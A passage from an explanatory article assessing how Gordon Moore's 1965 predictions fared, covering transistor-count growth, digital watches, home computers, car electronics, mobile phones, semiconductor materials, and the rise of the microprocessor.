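The other two factors had grown 640-fold in sixteen years, doubling about every 21 months. If cleverness had run out in 1975, growth should have dropped to about that rate at once, but Moore predicted that yearly doubling would continue for about five more years. He admitted in 1995 that he had known too much about upcoming products. Intel had a 64,000-bit CCD memory almost ready to announce and was working on a 256,000-bit one, and these would have kept the industry doubling yearly for a while.

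Neither chip reached the market. Around this time, engineers discovered that DRAMs occasionally lost bits at random because traces of radioactive material in their packages gave off alpha particles. These particles knocked electrons loose in the silicon and destroyed the charge that stood for a bit. CCDs are especially sensitive to this, which is also why they make good image sensors. Intel ended up using its CCD memories to study the problem in DRAMs.

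Without them, growth slowed immediately. Intel's first 64,000-bit memory was a DRAM, which Tuomi dates to 1979. It had four times as many components as the 1975 chips, so the number had doubled every two years. Under Moore's revised forecast, the most complex chip of 1979 should have had sixteen times as many. He was about right on the rate that growth would slow to, but the slowdown came earlier than he predicted.

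In 1995 Moore redrew the graph to show what he "should have said" in 1975, with the slope changing immediately at the CCD memory's 32,000 components. He found that later chips followed the combined trend of larger dice and finer lines very closely, and better than they followed a doubling every two years. He said he would have had much more reason to be proud of the prediction if he had believed his own data.

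In 2026, the largest ordinary processor dies have more than 100 billion transistors. If the count had kept doubling every year from 1959, they would have over a billion times as many.

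## Home computers, portable communications and other uses Moore foresaw

Before discussing costs, Moore predicted that cheap chips would lead to home computers "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and personal portable communications equipment. He added that an electronic wristwatch needed only a display to be feasible already. He gave no calculation for these forecasts, though he gave one for the component count, and he gave a date only for the watch. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Moore's Law, still proving itself true after 50 years* (2015), Moore explained that he "had to give some kind of a reason" why cheaper electronics mattered.

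Moore gave no dates for these predictions, so they can't be proved wrong, however long they take to come true. Some of the wording is also so vague that "personal portable communications equipment" arguably existed already in 1965, when some people carried pocket pagers. Admirers also read too much into the list. The Irish Times credits Moore with more or less anticipating self-driving cars, the iPad and the Apple Watch, yet he told its interviewer that he had never thought he would see autonomous cars on the freeways.

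Since the editors had asked Moore about the years up to 1975, that is a reasonable deadline for the uses as well.

| Use | First working example | By the end of 1975 | Wide sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital wristwatch | 1970 | On sale from many makers | Mid-1970s |
| Home computer | 1966 | Thousands of hobby kits | From 1977 |
| Electronic engine control | 1958 | Fuel injection on a minority of cars | About 1981 in the US |
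| Handheld mobile phone | 1973 | Prototypes only | 1990s |

### The wristwatch

Moore was too optimistic about the electronic wristwatch. The quartz crystal in a typical digital watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, and a circuit has to halve that number fifteen times to get one pulse per second. Fairchild's decade counter, the most complex chip on Moore's graph, had four stages that could each do one halving. A watchmaker would have needed four of these chips to produce the pulse and about six more to count seconds, minutes and hours, plus circuits to drive the display.

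Power was a worse problem. A button cell holds about a quarter of a watt-hour, so ten chips using ten milliwatts each, a modest figure for the time, would drain it in two and a half hours. Moore may have been thinking of CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power except when it switches. Frank Wanlass, who worked in Moore's laboratory, had invented it in 1963, but nobody was selling CMOS chips in 1965.

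According to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, the first digital watch, the $2,100 Pulsar that Hamilton unveiled on television in 1970, contained 44 chips and 4,000 bonding wires. It was notoriously unreliable until engineers at RCA reduced the timekeeping circuits to one chip. In 1974 the watchmaker Microma put the entire electronic system on a single chip and used a liquid crystal display. Silicon Valley Watcher's *A short 42 year history of high tech watches* notes that the chip was a CMOS design.

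Intel had bought the watchmaker Microma in 1972. Moore told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that the company hoped to add other functions to the watch, but chips were not yet small and powerful enough. By 1977 at least 60 American companies were making digital watches, according to the collectors' site ChipsEtc, and prices were falling so fast that Intel gave up. Moore kept wearing what he called "my $15 million watch", after the amount Intel had lost. He had been right that chips would make electronic watches cheap, but the low prices hurt companies trying to profit from them.

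### Home computers or terminals

A cartoon accompanying the article shows people standing in line to buy computers about the size of a modern laptop, according to the radar engineer Hugh Griffiths in IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2020). The cartoon leaves out Moore's alternative, a terminal connected to a central computer. That was the more obvious guess in 1965, because computers cost far too much for one person and Dartmouth College had just begun letting many students share one machine through terminals.

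Terminals did come first, but mostly in offices and universities. A few enthusiasts had computers at home early on, including Jim Sutherland, a Westinghouse engineer who built one from surplus parts in 1966. The first home computer to sell in any number was the Altair 8800, a kit that *Popular Electronics* introduced at the end of 1974 with an editorial declaring that the home computer had arrived. It had no keyboard or screen, so owners entered programs with switches. *The Independent* reports that the Altair's maker, Ed Roberts, expected at most 800 orders but had shipped 5,000 kits by August 1975.

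In 1977 Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack began selling assembled computers with keyboards. Radio Shack sold its computer in its own shops, much as in the cartoon in Moore's article. Only about 8% of American households had a computer in 1984. Home terminals reached a mass market later, mainly in France, where the telephone company began giving Minitel terminals to subscribers in the early 1980s.

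Moore's hedge suggests he was sure that components would become cheap but unsure whether a complete computer would. His forecast gave him reason to be more confident, because the Altair's processor had less than a tenth of the components he expected on a single chip by 1975. But a home computer also needs a keyboard, a screen and software, which his cost curves did not cover. He also did not foresee that the internet would let home computers serve as terminals for distant machines. He told The Irish Times that he had taken the internet for "just another minor communications network" and wished he had predicted its importance.

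Moore did not act on his home-computer forecast, and he told Engineer Live in 2005 that he had forgotten it. When he was Intel's chief executive, an engineer proposed a small home computer to him, but the only use they could think of was storing recipes. Moore "didn't think that was a very powerful application".

Moore described only a conversation, not a prototype or a formal decision, though people sometimes retell this as Intel turning down the personal computer. When he became chief executive in 1975, hobbyists were already buying the Altair, which used an Intel processor. Andrew Grove, who later succeeded him, was no more impressed by Apple's early products, and LAist quotes him as saying he could not imagine "anything except trivial applications".

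BBC News' *Moore's Law on chips marks 40th* (2005) says that the engineer's visit reminded Moore of his forecast. This is doubtful, because Moore says in the same piece that he was surprised to find home computers in his 1965 article when he reread it "a year or so ago".

### Cars and telephones

The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* says that computerized systems in cars were "scarcely even science fiction" in 1965. This is true of digital computers but not of electronic controls in general. Chrysler sold a few cars with electronic fuel injection in 1958, though the system was unreliable, and Volkswagen began selling cars with a better one in 1967. Both systems used separate components rather than integrated circuits.

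General Motors introduced a microprocessor to time the sparks in one Oldsmobile model for 1977, and by 1981 it had computer controls in nearly all its American gasoline cars. Cheap chips made this possible, but the immediate reason was emissions law, which required carmakers to control the mixture of fuel and air much more precisely.

Mobile phones existed in 1965 too, but they were car phones. The Los Angeles Times compares their radio transmitters to bucket seats. Martin Cooper of Motorola made a call from a handheld prototype in 1973, and Motorola put a handheld phone on sale ten years later for about $4,000. It took that long partly because chips had to improve, but also because regulators had to assign radio frequencies and phone companies had to build networks of base stations. The San Jose Mercury News gave a price of $2,000 for a brick-like cell phone in 1984 and about $100 for a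 pocket-sized one in 2005.

### Silicon, gallium arsenide and parts that don't shrink

Moore's technical predictions were more specific, and most of them were good. He expected silicon to remain the main material because the industry had developed its methods around silicon and its oxide, and because silicon was abundant and fairly cheap. Forty years later he made a similar argument to Engineer Live, saying that the industry had invested over $100 billion in integrated circuits, so any replacement would have to appear almost fully developed. In Courtland's *The Law That's Not a Law* (2015), he said that a silicon chip with several billion transistors was hard to beat.

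Moore favored silicon partly for its oxide, but Intel later replaced the oxide as the insulator in its transistors. Moore wrote in 2006 that this insulating layer was only a couple of molecules thick and leaked current. An experimental insulator reduced the leakage a hundredfold, and Intel began producing silicon chips with a material of this kind in 2007.

Moore correctly expected gallium arsenide, a compound in which electrons move faster than in silicon, to be important for microwave circuits. By the 1990s, many mobile phones used it to amplify the signals they sent. It did badly outside microwave circuits. The computer designer Seymour Cray used it for the logic circuits of his Cray-3, but his company delivered only one machine before going bankrupt in 1995. Silicon has since replaced it in many microwave uses as well, including Wi-Fi and car radar.

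Moore saw less scope for integration in linear circuits, because they often need inductors and large capacitors. Both store energy in a volume, so they can't shrink the way a transistor can. The capacitance of two plates with an insulator between them is εA/d, where A is the area of the plates, d is the thickness of the insulator and ε depends on the material. With silicon oxide a tenth of a micrometer thick, a square inch gives about 0.2 microfarads. A capacitor of one microfarad, a common value in amplifiers, would cover almost six of the wafers used in 1965, which were one inch in diameter.

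Engineers still put large-value capacitors next to the chip, and a smartphone contains hundreds of separate capacitors. Small inductors moved onto silicon in the 1990s, because radios at very high frequencies need less inductance. Moore expected piezoelectric crystals, which vibrate in response to a voltage, to do some of the tuning, and phones now use tiny piezoelectric filters to separate radio bands. He was wrong to expect that precise temperature control would make an oscillator on a chip as stable as a crystal one, and most electronic clocks still rely on quartz.

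The article ends by discussing radar. Moore wrote that phased arrays, which steer a beam electronically by coordinating many small antennas, could revolutionize radar if each antenna had its own integrated power source. He presented this only as a possibility. Griffiths calls the prediction "very sage". American early-warning radars with large numbers of transistor transmitters entered service around 1980.

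### Large systems

Moore thought the biggest potential was in large systems rather than consumer products, and his first example was the telephone network. A telephone line often carried many calls at different frequencies, and he expected digital filters on chips to separate them. Telephone companies mostly separated calls by time instead, with each call taking its turn on the line thousands of times a second. This method also depended on chips, so Moore was right that telephone companies would need them, though mostly not for the filters he expected.

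Moore also expected chips to switch telephone calls. The American telephone company AT&T opened its first large electronic exchange in May 1965, a month after the article, but that exchange used separate transistors to control mechanical contacts. France had a digital exchange in service by 1970, and AT&T opened one for long-distance calls in Chicago in January 1976. The prediction came true roughly within Moore's ten years, although most subscribers weren't served by digital exchanges until the 1980s or later.

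Moore suggested that computer designers might distribute memory throughout the machine instead of concentrating it in one unit. By the end of the 1960s, IBM was selling a computer with a small, fast chip memory close to the processor, in addition to its main memory. Computers still have a central memory, but they now also have several layers of this faster memory, and their disk drives and graphics processors have memory of their own.

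Moore's hope that software might turn logic diagrams into chips has a more mixed record. In Gibbs' 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore recalled that about four engineers had designed Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, in nine months, while a current chip took about 400 engineers and four years. The work therefore grew from 36 engineer-months to 19,200, or more than 500-fold. The Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors, about 3,300 times as many as the 4004, so the number of transistors per engineer-month rose only about sixfold. Software now does much of what Moore described for simpler chips, but leading processors still need very large teams.

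### What Moore left out

The article mentions neither pocket calculators nor microprocessors, although Griffiths mistakenly describes its graph as a count of transistors in microprocessors. It mentions memory made from integrated circuits, but only as a way to reorganize computers, not as a standard product that a chipmaker could sell to everyone. Calculators, microprocessors and standard memory chips were the products that gave manufacturers a reason to make chips with thousands of components.

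Such products could also cover the design costs that had worried Moore in 1965. He told Gibbs that Intel chose memory as its first product because it was complex yet useful in all kinds of digital equipment. The microprocessor solved the same problem for logic, because a manufacturer could make one processor for customers to program instead of a new circuit for each customer.

Intel turned to a general-purpose processor because it was short of engineers. The Japanese calculator company Busicom wanted about 13 complex custom chips, far more than Intel's small staff could design. Intel engineer Ted Hoff saw that one general-purpose processor could do the work for all the calculators and would be about as complex as the memory chips Intel was already making. The resulting chip, the 4004, had 2,300 transistors in 1971, compared with 4,096 components on Moore's trend line for that year.

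The 1965 article forecast enough components per chip for a processor by 1971, but Moore recalled that the industry had regarded the idea as something for "someday". Intel at first saw the processor mainly as a way into the calculator business, though Hoff also suggested using it in elevators and traffic lights. Busicom, which had paid part of the development cost, owned the rights until Intel got them back for all uses by returning Busicom's $65,000.
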